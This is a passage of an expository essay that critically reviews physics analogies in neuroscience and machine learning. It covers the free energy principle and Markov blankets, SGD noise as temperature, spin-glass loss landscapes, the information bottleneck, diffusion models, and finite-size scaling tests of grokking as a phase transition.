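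They also found that the 2013 argument left out parts of the circulation without justification. Some later versions assume no circulation between the groups. When Biehl and colleagues combined one such assumption with step 2, the four groups formed a chain in which sensory variables could affect internal ones only through active ones, as if signals from the eyes could reach the brain only through the muscles.

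Biehl and colleagues' third objection is to the claim that the internal states encode the correct posterior. The 2013 argument required that a small change in the internal or active states leave the divergence between q and the posterior unchanged. But a divergence can be constant without being zero, so q could still differ from the posterior. Biehl and colleagues left open whether someone could repair the argument.

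Aguilera and colleagues examined how many systems meet the conditions, using the simplest suitable kind, in which all influences are linear and weak. They found blankets without circulation between the groups only for a narrow range of connection strengths, and only when the system and its environment affected each other symmetrically. Living things and their environments rarely do this. For example, a bacterium swimming towards sugar responds to the sugar in one way and changes it in another.

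Their other objection is to step 6, which treats the average motion of all systems in a given blanket state as identical to the change in the most likely state over time. In their linear systems, the two agreed only when there was no noise and the agent observed its environment without affecting it. In simulations, they diverged even with very little noise. Similarly, natural selection may favour fitness across a population, but we can't predict from this what a particular animal will do next, because that depends on its history.

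*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) tested for a Markov blanket in a simulation with strong, nonlinear interactions. Two chemicals react and diffuse, forming spots that take in one chemical, release the other, divide, compete and die. Pearson defined the blanket as the net flow of both chemicals across a spot's edge, and compared the concentration inside the spot with the concentration in a ring just outside it. Across about 96,000 observations of spots, the inside carried 0.075 nats of information about the outside. If the blanket worked, this figure should have fallen to nearly zero among spots with the same flow, but it rose to 0.130 nats.

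The information rose because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so anyone who knows the flow and one side can estimate the other. When Pearson used the concentrations at the edge as the blanket, the information fell, but only to 0.061 nats. A band of the surroundings about as thick as a spot's radius did screen off everything beyond it, as it would in any medium with short-range influences. Pearson does not count this as evidence of inference. The result does not rule out some other blanket for the spots, but finding one by trying boundaries until one works would not be a discovery about the spots.

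### Tools or things

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) object to what Friston and others conclude from Markov blankets. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term for a feature of statistical models. If the season affects how much it rains, and rain makes the pavement wet, then rain is a blanket between the season and the pavement, though it is not the boundary of an object. Bruineberg and colleagues call these "Pearl blankets" and contrast them with "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between an organism and the world. They argue that Friston blankets require strong assumptions of their own, and that writers often use the mathematics of one kind to support claims about the other. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the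 warning but see a continuum between the two. They may be right, but anyone who claims that a blanket marks the edge of a mind still has to explain what makes it more than a feature of the model.

Friston replies that he never claimed more. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, he points out how often the founding papers use phrases such as "as if" and "appears to". In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) argue that the principle does not confuse a model with the thing modelled, because it is a scientist's model of things that can themselves be treated as modelling their surroundings. But if "as if" inference applies to everything with a boundary, we cannot use it to identify which things have minds or are alive. Some sympathetic theorists now accept this limit. *A Matter of Time* (2026) presents a theory of agency that uses Markov blankets, but treats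 them as redescriptions of an organization that one must establish by other means.

The philosopher Andrews argues in *The math is not the territory* (2021) that both supporters and critics have largely misjudged the principle. They treat it as a theory of the brain or of life, and critics then complain that it makes no falsifiable predictions. Andrews regards it as mathematics for building models, with no empirical commitments of its own. Friston and other supporters have likewise said that it is unfalsifiable and was never meant to be a hypothesis. They compare it to the principle of stationary action in mechanics, from which physicists derive the equations of motion for many kinds of systems.

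Treating the free energy principle as a mathematical principle answers the complaint about falsifiability, but it makes the derivation matter more. A mathematical principle needs a valid proof, and Biehl's and Aguilera's groups say this one is missing. The comparison with mechanics also has a weak point. A physicist who applies stationary action to a pendulum uses a mass and a length that anyone can measure separately, whereas researchers who apply Friston's principle often infer an animal's model from the behaviour they want to explain.

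Supporters have answered some of the technical objections. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) discuss an ambiguity that Aguilera and colleagues found in earlier papers, but say that the critics misread how surprise and free energy are related. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) grants that two of the disputed derivations are largely correct, and agrees that the version of the principle based on states does not suit certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version based on paths, or whole histories of a system, would avoid the problem. *On Bayesian mechanics*, a later review by supporters, starts from paths but returns to states to "say more meaningful things". The principle thus seems to lose content as it becomes more general.

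### Neurons in a dish

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, including Friston, accept that the principle can arguably describe any biological data. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023), they therefore tested whether it could predict data they had not yet used. They grew cortical cells from rat embryos on a grid of 64 electrodes and stimulated them through 32 of them. Two hidden sources, each on half the time, controlled the pulses. Half of the 32 electrodes followed the first source with a probability of 75% and the second with a probability of 25%, and the other half did the reverse. The cells received 256 patterns, one per second, in each of 100 sessions.

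Many of the cells came to respond mainly to one of the sources, so the cultures had partly unmixed the signals. The researchers then fitted a simple model network to the first ten sessions and predicted the other 90 by adjusting its connections in the direction that reduced free energy. They compared the predicted connection strengths with those estimated from the data. The squared error was less than 4% of the squared size of the strengths, so the predicted strengths could still be off by up to about 20% overall. The model also predicted over 80% of the responses in the last session. These figures would be more informative if compared with the error from assuming that nothing changes after session ten.

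Drugs that made the cells more or less excitable disrupted learning. In the model, excitability represents the prior probability that a source is on, and changing that probability from 50% to 80% or 20% also disrupted learning. But almost any theory predicts that a network that is far too active or too quiet will learn badly. A riskier prediction of the model is that overexcited cultures should learn well if the sources are on 80% of the time.

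A 2025 review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls this experiment "the most direct evidence yet" that such cultures perform Bayesian inference. The experiment is good evidence for the learning rule but hardly favours the principle over its rivals. Isomura and colleagues began with a standard equation for the activity of cells, worked out which cost function that activity minimizes, and showed that it has the same form as F. The learning rule that follows from this cost function is Hebb's, plus a correction that keeps activity within bounds. They cite a theorem that any network that minimizes a cost function can be interpreted as performing Bayesian inference, so they could have interpreted the activity this way whatever cost function they had found.

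The main results do not include predictions from competing rules. Isomura and colleagues argue that simple Hebbian rules fail at this task and that the principle is needed to find the right balance between Hebb's rule and the correction. That is a reason to look for a rule with this balance, but physiologists could also find it by measuring how synapses change. If they arrived at the same rule, they would predict the same learning curves without mentioning free energy.

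## Temperature, entropy and compression in training networks

Metalworkers anneal a metal by heating it and letting it cool slowly, so that its atoms have time to settle into a low-energy arrangement. If the metal cools too fast, defects freeze in. In 1983 Scott Kirkpatrick, who had devised the standard spin-glass model with David Sherrington, and his IBM colleagues Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi turned this process into an optimization method called simulated annealing. One problem they applied it to was arranging circuits on a chip with as little wiring as possible.

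The program proposes a small random change, such as swapping two circuits. It accepts any change that lowers the cost, and accepts a change that raises the cost by ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE/T). A change that adds 1 to the cost has a 37% chance of being accepted at T = 1, but only about a 5 in 100,000 chance at T = 0.1. The program starts with a high T and gradually lowers it. The acceptance rule that Kirkpatrick and his colleagues used guarantees that the arrangements follow the Boltzmann distribution if T stays fixed for long enough.

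In 1984 Stuart and Donald Geman proved that sufficiently slow cooling almost certainly leads to the best solution. Their schedule keeps the temperature T proportional to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. If T reaches some value after a thousand steps, it takes a million steps to reach half that value and a trillion to reach a quarter. In practice people cool much faster and accept a good solution that may not be the best.

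### Minibatch noise as heat

Simulated annealing has a temperature by design. Theorists later argued that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of training networks, has one too. At each step, SGD computes the gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of B examples, because using the whole training set would be slow. The minibatch gradient equals the full-training-set gradient plus a random error, which jostles the weights much as molecules jostle a speck of dust.

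Consider a single weight x near the bottom of a valley, where the loss is ½ax². Each step changes x by −η(ax + error), where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and the error has variance s²/B. Once the spread of x has settled, its variance V is the same before and after a step:

V = (1 − ηa)²V + η²s²/B

For small steps this gives V ≈ ηs²/(2aB). A particle with energy ½ax² at temperature T (with Boltzmann's constant set to 1) has a variance of T/a, so the two agree if

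T = ηs²/(2B)

The temperature is therefore proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

This argument holds only for small steps. At ηa = 1 the true variance is twice the approximate value, and at ηa = 2 training becomes unstable. A real network also has many weights, which share one temperature only if the noise is equally strong in every direction and everywhere in weight space. The weights also need time to reach equilibrium, and developers usually lower the learning rate before that can happen.

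The formula suggests doubling the learning rate when the batch size doubles. In 2017 Priya Goyal and colleagues used this rule to train an image classifier in an hour, with batches of 8,192 images. But the rule doesn't depend on equilibrium, because half as many steps, each twice as long and with twice the batch size, cover the same distance and add up to the same amount of noise.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, proved that the weights settle into a Boltzmann distribution for the loss only if the noise is uniform. Otherwise, SGD balances entropy against a different function, which depends on the data and the network's design. They measured the noise in several small image classifiers and found that it was almost zero in all but 0.3% to 2% of directions.

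Some directions are therefore much hotter than others. When such directions influence one another, the weights can keep circulating even after their overall distribution has stopped changing, as water does in a pot heated from below. Chaudhari and Soatto looked for this circulation by training a small network for 100,000 passes through its data. The weights' movements contained slow rhythms and stayed correlated over long periods, as one would expect from closed loops rather than random jostling. A slow drift along a flat valley could look similar, so this is weaker evidence than the direct measurement of the noise.

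Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe how noise affects the time it takes to escape from a valley. If the noise were uniform, the escape time would grow exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by T, so halving the learning rate would turn a thousand steps into roughly a million. With a squared-error loss, however, the noise grows with the loss. Mori and colleagues found that the escape time then follows a power law, so halving the learning rate only multiplies it by a constant.

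### What the thermodynamics of training recovers

Recent work has tested which thermodynamic relations hold outside equilibrium. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) measured a temperature instead of assuming one. They trained image classifiers at many fixed learning rates, estimated the entropy S of the fluctuating weights, and defined the temperature as the rise in average loss U per unit of entropy, T = dU/dS. In networks too small to fit all their training data, this temperature rose steadily with the learning rate, and each network had the lowest value of U − TS at its own temperature. The definition guarantees part of the second result, because it makes the slope of U − TS zero at the observed state, but it does not guarantee that the temperature rises steadily with the learning rate.

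In larger networks, the temperature fell towards zero at low learning rates. When a network fits every example perfectly, the gradient for each example is zero, and so is the noise in the training updates. Physical heat, by contrast, keeps jostling a system even in its state of lowest energy.

In *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, for 9,000 steps and then lowered the learning rate over the last 1,000. The final loss was close to 3.145 plus 110 times the final learning rate, so halving a final rate of 0.0006 reduced the loss by about 0.033. This linear relation does not show that all directions share a temperature, because in the valley described above each direction adds ηs²/(4B) to the loss, and the total is proportional to η even if s² varies between directions.

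The relation failed when the final learning rate was very low, and the best final rate was about 0.00005, not zero. According to Liu and colleagues, this is because lowering the learning rate reduces the noise but also shortens the steps, so the weights may stop moving before they have settled. Metalworkers face the same problem when they cool metal too fast. Liu and colleagues calculated that, for a simple valley, the best schedule immediately halves the learning rate and then lowers it roughly as 1/t.

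A closer match with thermodynamics has a different explanation, based on normalization layers. Many networks contain these layers, which make the output independent of the overall size of the weights before them. In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) studied networks in which this holds for all the weights. They compared the size of the weights to the volume of a gas, and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, to pressure. If the training noise is uniform, these quantities obey the ideal gas law. In a real image classifier, the noise strength varied with the training settings, but a Maxwell relation, an equation linking changes in entropy to changes in other thermodynamic quantities, still held to within about 3%.

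Itin (2026) showed in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* that the Maxwell relation follows from the network's scale symmetry. Suppose someone doubles every weight, multiplies the learning rate by four and divides the weight decay by four. Doubling the weights halves the gradients, so each gradient step becomes twice as long. Weight decay still removes the same fraction of the weights, because that fraction is the product of the learning rate and the decay setting. Training therefore follows the same course at twice the scale, and its entropy must change by a fixed amount. The Maxwell relation expresses this change, so it holds whether or not the network is in equilibrium.

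The term "temperature" can also suggest the wrong prediction. In *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to reverse sequences of tokens, then raised or lowered the learning rate fivefold. The transformer's updates fluctuated less at the higher rate, whereas those of a simple linear model fluctuated more. They attribute this to the finite length of the steps, which has nearly the same effect as adding (η/4)|∇L|² to the loss L, where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. On this account, a higher learning rate pushes the weights harder towards regions with small gradients, and a transformer has many such regions. In the earlier *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) used the added term to show that training tends to equalize the gradients of different layers. The result resembles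 the equal sharing of energy in a system at equilibrium, but they derived it without assuming equilibrium.

In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) checked six ordinary features of training, including minibatch noise, the learning rate and weight decay, and found that none supplies noise that is uniform and independent of the current weights. Uniform noise that Dong added to the weights met both conditions by design, as the temperature in simulated annealing does.

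### Loss surfaces as spin glasses

If noise corresponds to heat, the loss corresponds to energy, and the loss landscape might resemble the energy landscape of a known material. In 2015, Anna Choromanska and colleagues proposed that this material is a spin glass. They studied networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive totals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The output of such a network is a sum over active paths, each contributing its starting input multiplied by all the weights along the path. The energy of a spin glass in which spins interact in groups is also a sum of products, with random coefficients.

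Mathematicians had already worked out that when such a spin glass is large, nearly all its local minima have energies close to the lowest possible energy. At higher energies, most points where the slope is zero are saddles, from which the system can still move downhill. If the loss of a large network has the same form, training should rarely get stuck in a bad minimum. Choromanska and colleagues trained many small networks to recognize handwritten digits, and found that the final losses varied less among the larger ones. This result fits their theory, but it also fits any other theory in which large networks are easy to train.

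The derivation assumes far more independence than a network has. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units each and one output has a million paths, with 10,000 starting at each input. The derivation treats the inputs to these paths as a million independent random numbers, although the network has only 100 inputs. It also treats whether each path is active as random and unrelated to the input, although the input and the weights determine this. In the same year, Choromanska and her colleagues invited other researchers to remove these assumptions.

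In 2016 Kenji Kawaguchi proved that networks whose units apply no nonlinear function have no bad local minima when the loss is the squared error. His proof supports the conclusion about bad minima without relying on the comparison to spin glasses. Huang and Deng note that deep networks of this kind can still have saddles so flat that the curvature can't be used to find a direction that lowers the loss. They also say that nobody has verified the spin-glass assumptions for the networks people use in practice.

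Another test of the analogy is to compare how glasses and networks change over time. A glass ages, meaning that its atoms rearrange more slowly the longer it has been since it cooled. In 2018 Marco Baity-Jesi and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the spin-glass paper, measured how far a network's weights moved between different moments of training. Large networks slowed down because more and more directions in the loss landscape became flat, not because barriers trapped them. Once the loss was near zero, the weights kept drifting along the bottom of the landscape. The details differed from those of the spin-glass models, so they concluded that the landscapes have different statistical properties. Networks too small to fit their data did behave like typical glasses.

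Other researchers found in 2018 that paths of low loss connect solutions reached by separate training runs, whereas high barriers separate the deep valleys of this kind of spin glass. Comparing networks to spin glasses was useful because it directed attention to saddles and away from bad local minima, but the comparison fits the large networks it was proposed for less well than it fits smaller ones.

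### The information bottleneck

In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby used noise and entropy to explain why networks generalize. They drew on the information bottleneck, which Tishby had helped to invent, a method for summarizing an input by keeping information about some target and discarding the rest. They argued that each layer of a network learns such a summary, and they tracked how much information each layer carried about the input and about the correct answer.

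Their main example was a small network with 12 binary inputs, which allow 4,096 patterns. They divided the output of each unit into 30 bins and calculated the information from the binned values. Training began with a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about both the input and the answer. In the much longer compression phase that followed, the layers lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to minibatch noise, which dominates the gradient once the loss is low. On their account, the weights then spread out at random, their entropy rises, and the layers lose irrelevant details of the input. They thought this compression was the reason deep networks generalize.

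The fly's spikes that Strong and colleagues recorded varied between showings of the same movement, but an ordinary network always produces the same activity for the same input. This makes it problematic to measure how much information a layer has about the input. If the 4,096 inputs produce 4,096 different patterns of activity in a layer, the layer has 12 bits of information about the input both before and after training. If the input can vary continuously, the information is usually infinite. The measured changes therefore depend on the bins used to group the activity values.

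Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2018 how the bins can produce compression. The units in the original network used the function tanh, which levels off at −1 and +1. Suppose a unit's total is 1 for one input and 2 for another. Its outputs are 0.76 and 0.96, which fall into different bins. If training triples the weights, the totals become 3 and 6 and the outputs become 0.995 and 0.99999, which fall into the same bin. The measured information has dropped, although the outputs still differ. In a ReLU, the outputs would instead move apart, from 1 and 2 to 3 and 6.

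When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLUs, the compression phase generally disappeared, but the networks could still generalize. Some networks that did compress generalized poorly. Compression also occurred in tanh networks trained on the whole dataset at every step, without minibatch noise. This last result is the most damaging to the thermodynamic part of the theory, in which that noise causes compression.

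In the public review of Saxe and colleagues' paper, Tishby replied that they had estimated the information badly, and that he and Shwartz-Ziv did find compression in ReLU networks. He was partly right. In 2019 Ivan Chelombiev and colleagues estimated information with bins that adapt to each layer's activity, and found that compression does not require an activation function that levels off. But the amount of compression varied greatly between networks that differed only in their starting weights, and only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalization.

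Also in 2019, Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues made the information finite by adding a little noise to every unit. They found that the information falls when a layer gives similar activity to inputs of the same class. This clustering is real, and researchers can measure it from the distances between patterns of activity, without calculating information.

### Diffusion models

In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues built the first diffusion model by applying a process from non-equilibrium thermodynamics to images and training a network to reverse it. The process is like a drop of ink spreading through water until no trace of its shape remains, which nobody sees happen in reverse.

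The forward process gradually turns an image into noise. At each step, every number x in the image shrinks a little and receives some random noise ε, drawn from a bell curve with variance 1:

xₜ = √(1 − β) xₜ₋₁ + √β ε

Here β is small and may change from step to step. One can also jump directly to any step:

xₜ = √A x₀ + √(1 − A) ε

where A is the product of all the factors (1 − β) so far. In an influential version from 2020, Jonathan Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and raised β from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the end, each number retained only about 0.6% of its original size, and the rest was noise.

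If the steps are small enough, the reverse of each step also follows a bell curve, so the network has to learn little more than its centre. In Ho's version, training works as follows:

1. Take an image from the training set and choose a step at random.
2. Add the amount of noise that belongs to that step, using the second formula.
3. Have the network estimate the noise from the noisy image and the step number.
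4. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared error of the estimate.

To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise and works backwards. With ε′ for the network's estimate and z for fresh noise, each step is

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − β ε′/√(1 − A))/√(1 − β) + √β z

Suppose the data consist of only two values, +1 and −1, equally often. Near the start of generation, when A = 0.01, a noisy value of 0.7 is only slightly more likely to have come from +1 than from −1, and the best estimate of the original is 0.07. When A reaches 0.5, the best estimate for the same noisy value is 0.76. The program therefore moves gradually towards one of the two values, and early mistakes are easy to correct.

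This borrowing succeeded largely because its assumptions are true by design. Researchers add the noise to the images themselves, so they don't have to test whether it is uniform or follows a bell curve. They also choose the temperature in simulated annealing, whereas the shape of minibatch noise depends on the data. Diffusion models also avoid the wait for equilibrium that made Boltzmann machines slow to train, because the second formula directly produces a training example from any step, along with the correct answer.

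Later researchers found they could do without much of the physics. In 2021 Yang Song and colleagues showed that a process without random noise can produce the same distribution of images at every step as the noisy one. Flow matching trains a network to move samples along paths from noise to data, and needs no thermodynamics. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) treats flow matching and diffusion as two views of the same transport problem.

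The thermodynamic account also does not explain why the images are new. A network that learned the exact reversal for its training set would only reproduce that set, just as the exact reversal in the example always ends at +1 or −1. Diffusion models produce new images because the network learns an approximation that also works between the training images. The physics of diffusion is the same for a model that only copies, so researchers have to study the network and the data to explain why this approximation is good.

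## Phase transitions in training

A network sometimes learns something new within a small part of its training run, and researchers often call this a phase change or phase transition. Descriptions based on temperature and entropy instead present training as a gradual settling of the weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses "phase change" for a change early in the training of language models.

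Each layer of a transformer contains several attention mechanisms, called heads, that work in parallel. An induction head completes sequences that appeared earlier in the text. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, the head raises the probability of "Dalloway". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that gives each token information about the token before it, so the position of "Dalloway" includes the information that "Mrs" came before. When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head attends to that position and copies "Dalloway".

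Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Most of the benefit appeared in a short period when induction heads also formed, and the loss curve had a visible bump during the same period. Models with only one layer, which cannot form such heads, did not go through the change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the benefit shifted too. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the benefit. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational. The group also had a practical concern that dangerous behaviour might appear just as abruptly.

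Elhage and other members of the group used "phase change" again that year for superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions. For example, a network might have to encode two non-negative numbers, x₁ and x₂, as a single number h and then reconstruct them. It can ignore x₂ and send h = x₁. Or it can use superposition, sending h = x₁ − x₂ and reading a positive h as x₁ and a negative h as x₂. This recovers both numbers exactly if at least one of them is zero, but not otherwise.

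Suppose that each number is nonzero with probability q, that nonzero values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that errors in x₂ count a tenth as much as errors in x₁. The average squared error is then q/30 for the first strategy and 11q²/60 for superposition, so superposition is better when q is below 2/11, or about 18%. At q = 2/11, the best strategy changes abruptly and the slope of the lowest achievable loss jumps, as in a first-order transition.

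The researchers said they meant "phase change" in the general sense of a discontinuous change, without taking the limit of infinite size. The switch is perfectly sharp in a network with only a few weights because the calculation includes only the best weights, as if the network were at absolute zero. If the weights also fluctuated among slightly worse settings, a network this small would switch gradually.

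### What a phase transition requires

Before physicists call a steep curve a phase transition, they need an order parameter and a size variable that they can increase while keeping the system otherwise comparable. As the size grows, the change in the order parameter has to sharpen, and the fluctuations at the changeover have to grow beyond what independent parts would produce. Physicists call the study of these trends finite-size scaling.

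Training time is an awkward control parameter because a network halfway through training is usually still changing, whereas a magnet can settle at each temperature. The amount of training data works better, since researchers can train a separate network to the end for each amount. Capabilities that appear only in larger models are a different case, because the control parameter is the size of the network.

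A perceptron, one of the simplest learning machines, shows what a real transition looks like. It is a single artificial unit that answers yes or no depending on the sign of its total input. Suppose a teacher perceptron has N weights, each +1 or −1, and a student has to find them from examples of the teacher's answers. A candidate that agrees with 85% of the teacher's weights gives the wrong answer to about 25% of random inputs, so each example rules it out with a probability of 25%. But there are a great many such candidates. The table gives the average number of wrong candidates, at all levels of agreement, that fit every example:

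| Examples per weight | 100 weights | 1,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | about 5 | about 2 million |
| 1.5 | about 0.3 | about 1 in 2 million |

The more weights there are, the more abruptly the wrong candidates disappear. The last to go are still wrong on about a quarter of inputs, so the student reaches the right answer suddenly. The average number of surviving candidates is higher than the typical number, because a few unlucky sets of examples leave many survivors. A fuller calculation, published by Géza Györgyi in 1990, puts the transition for infinitely large perceptrons at about 1.245 examples per weight. This result is about which weights fit the examples, and finding them may still be very hard.

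### Theories of grokking and copying

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on arithmetic could fit their training examples early but answer new ones badly for a long time, then quite suddenly get nearly all the new ones right. They called this delayed generalization "grokking". The standard task is addition modulo p, which works like adding hours on a clock with p hours. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2.

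Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, studied one network that learns modular addition and another that learns a cubic function of one hidden direction in its input. Their order parameter is how closely the weights of each hidden unit align with the pattern the network has to learn. For the cubic task, the outcome depends on a single combination of settings:

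u = n²σₐ²/(σ⁴dN)

Here n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, N the number of hidden units and σ² the strength of the noise in training, while σₐ² sets the size of the output weights. When u is small, every unit's alignment fluctuates around zero. At a critical value, about 30 in the paper's example, new valleys appear in which units are well aligned. Some units move into them while others stay behind, much as droplets form in a vapour, and with enough data all of them align. The formula predicts that doubling the number of examples quadruples u and doubling the number of hidden units halves it.

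This theory meets the physicists' standard for a large class of idealized networks, but it does not explain the delay that gives grokking its name. It describes networks at equilibrium, so it does not describe how they change during training. Rubin and colleagues also simplified the data in a way that removes the gap between performance on training and test examples, although they found the same changes in hidden units with finite datasets. A first-order transition could cause a delay, because a system can remain in its old state for a long time, as supercooled water does. Showing that this happens in grokking would require studying the course of training.

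Lavie and colleagues analysed how an attention head learns to copy the previous token, which is the first half of an induction head. They compared two attention patterns, one that treats all tokens in the sequence equally and one that picks out the previous token. With softmax attention, which most transformers use, the network jumped from the first pattern to the second at about 300 training sequences. The theory correctly predicted this first-order transition and how the number of training sequences at which it occurs changes with sequence length and the number of different tokens.

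With linear attention, which leaves out the exponential function, the network trained on the same task went through a continuous transition from ignoring the context to using all of it equally. The theory predicted this transition at 23 sequences, but in experiments it occurred at about 100. Copying then emerged gradually over several hundred more sequences. Lavie and colleagues call this second change a crossover because the network had already broken the relevant symmetry at the first transition, leaving nothing to produce another singularity.

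A small change in the attention formula determines whether copying emerges suddenly or gradually, and therefore whether researchers could anticipate it. The theory covers a single layer trained only to copy, and Lavie and colleagues leave open whether adding the second layer of an induction head would change the kind of transition.

### Testing grokking with networks of different sizes

In March 2026, Bi, Zhang and colleagues applied finite-size scaling to grokking in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They trained transformers on addition modulo p and used p as the size variable. It had to be prime so that problems of different sizes had the same algebraic structure. The control parameter was the fraction of the p² possible sums that the network saw in training. For each combination of 13 primes and 10 training fractions, they used 50 random seeds (different starting weights),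 for a total of 6,500 networks for addition alone.

Their order parameter describes the network's internal activity on sums it has not seen. The activity varies in up to 128 directions. The researchers ranked these by how much of the variation each accounts for, and took

m = ln(share of the top five directions / share of all the others)

The measure m is 0 if the top five account for half the variation and 4.6 if they account for 99%. Earlier work had found that networks that learn modular addition organize their activity in a few regular patterns, so m should be high after grokking. Bi and colleagues averaged m over the end of each run. As p grew, the rise in m became steeper and concentrated around one training fraction.

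To locate the transition they used a version of the Binder cumulant, which the physicist Kurt Binder introduced for magnets in 1981:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

In a magnet, m is the magnetization and the brackets stand for averages over its fluctuations. Well above the critical temperature, m follows a bell curve around zero, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ is exactly 3⟨m²⟩², so U is 0. Well below it, m is nearly always close to one of two opposite values, so ⟨m⁴⟩ is close to ⟨m²⟩² and U is about 2/3. U changes more steeply between these two values in larger magnets. At the critical temperature, the fluctuations look alike at every size, so the curves of U against temperature for different sizes all cross there. In a crossover, the curves would not share a common point.

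A training run has no thermal fluctuations to average over, so Bi and colleagues averaged over random seeds instead. Their curves for different primes p crossed near a training fraction of 0.39, and the crossing point did not shift significantly as p increased. They then repeated the test with larger primes and more closely spaced training fractions.

| | First grid | Finer grid |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
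| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Common crossing | 0.39 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Advantage of a power law over levelling off (ΔAIC) | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

To study the fluctuations, they measured how much m varied between seeds and how the peak of this variation grew with p. At a phase transition the peak should keep growing as a power law, whereas in a crossover it should level off. They compared a power law with the curve A(1 − exp(−bp)), which levels off, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that penalizes both errors and extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the difference in AIC depends only on their errors. With one peak per prime, the difference was 11.4, which means the levelling-off curve had about 2.4 times the squared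 error of the power law. On the finer grid, the difference was 16.8, which means it had about 16 times the squared error.

Whether the transition is continuous or first-order is unresolved. The first grid suggested a continuous transition. On the finer grid, however, the lowest values of U became negative for the two largest primes, which can be a sign of a first-order transition. Such a transition should also split the seeds near the boundary into two groups, some with low m and some with high m. Bi and colleagues looked for these groups but found a single peak each time. Their attempts to measure the transition's exponents also gave inconsistent results.

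### How strong the evidence is

Bi and colleagues' experiment provides much stronger evidence than a steep curve alone, because it could have failed. For example, the curves might not have sharpened, or their crossings might have drifted apart. They also found similar results for subtraction and multiplication. But the evidence has several weaknesses.

The network had a width of 128 for every value of p. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that at much larger p the network might run out of capacity, so one cannot simply extrapolate this series to infinity. Training also stopped after at most 40,000 steps for every prime, although the training set grows as p². At a training fraction of 0.4, a run could last more than 10,000 passes through the data at p = 53 but only about 325 at p = 397. Some of the networks that failed to generalize at large p might have succeeded with more training, in which case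 the measured boundary partly reflects the step limit.

Taking fluctuations across seeds also changes what they mean. In a magnet, the fluctuations at a given temperature determine how strongly it responds to a small magnetic field. Differences between separately trained networks have no such known connection with a response. And m is nearly always positive here, so U no longer runs from 0 to 2/3. If the seeds follow a bell curve with average M and standard deviation s, then

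U = (2/3)/(1 + s²/M²)²

A common crossing then shows only that the seeds vary by the same proportion of their average at that training fraction, whatever the prime.

The growing peak has a similar problem. Physicists multiply the variance of a magnet's order parameter by the magnet's size before looking for growth. Bi and colleagues multiplied the variance of their order parameter, m, by the number of seeds, which was always 50, so the variance itself must have grown. In a magnet, the variance could not keep growing, because the magnetization per spin has a maximum. But m has no upper limit, so the seeds may differ more at large p partly because successful networks reach higher values of m there.

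Finally, their comparison with the power law rules out only one simple model of a crossover, the curve A(1 − exp(−bp)), which never rises faster than in proportion to p. A peak that rises faster than that at first and levels off later would also fit a power law better than this curve over a limited range, and the largest prime is less than eight times the smallest. Training wider networks for longer at larger p, and trying S-shaped alternatives to the power law, would address most of these weaknesses.

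### Claims from a single model

Other researchers have claimed phase transitions from a network of one size. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write in the style of Shakespeare one character at a time. Across five random seeds, several measures changed together at around 230 to 250 epochs (passes through the data), though the loss fell smoothly. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply.

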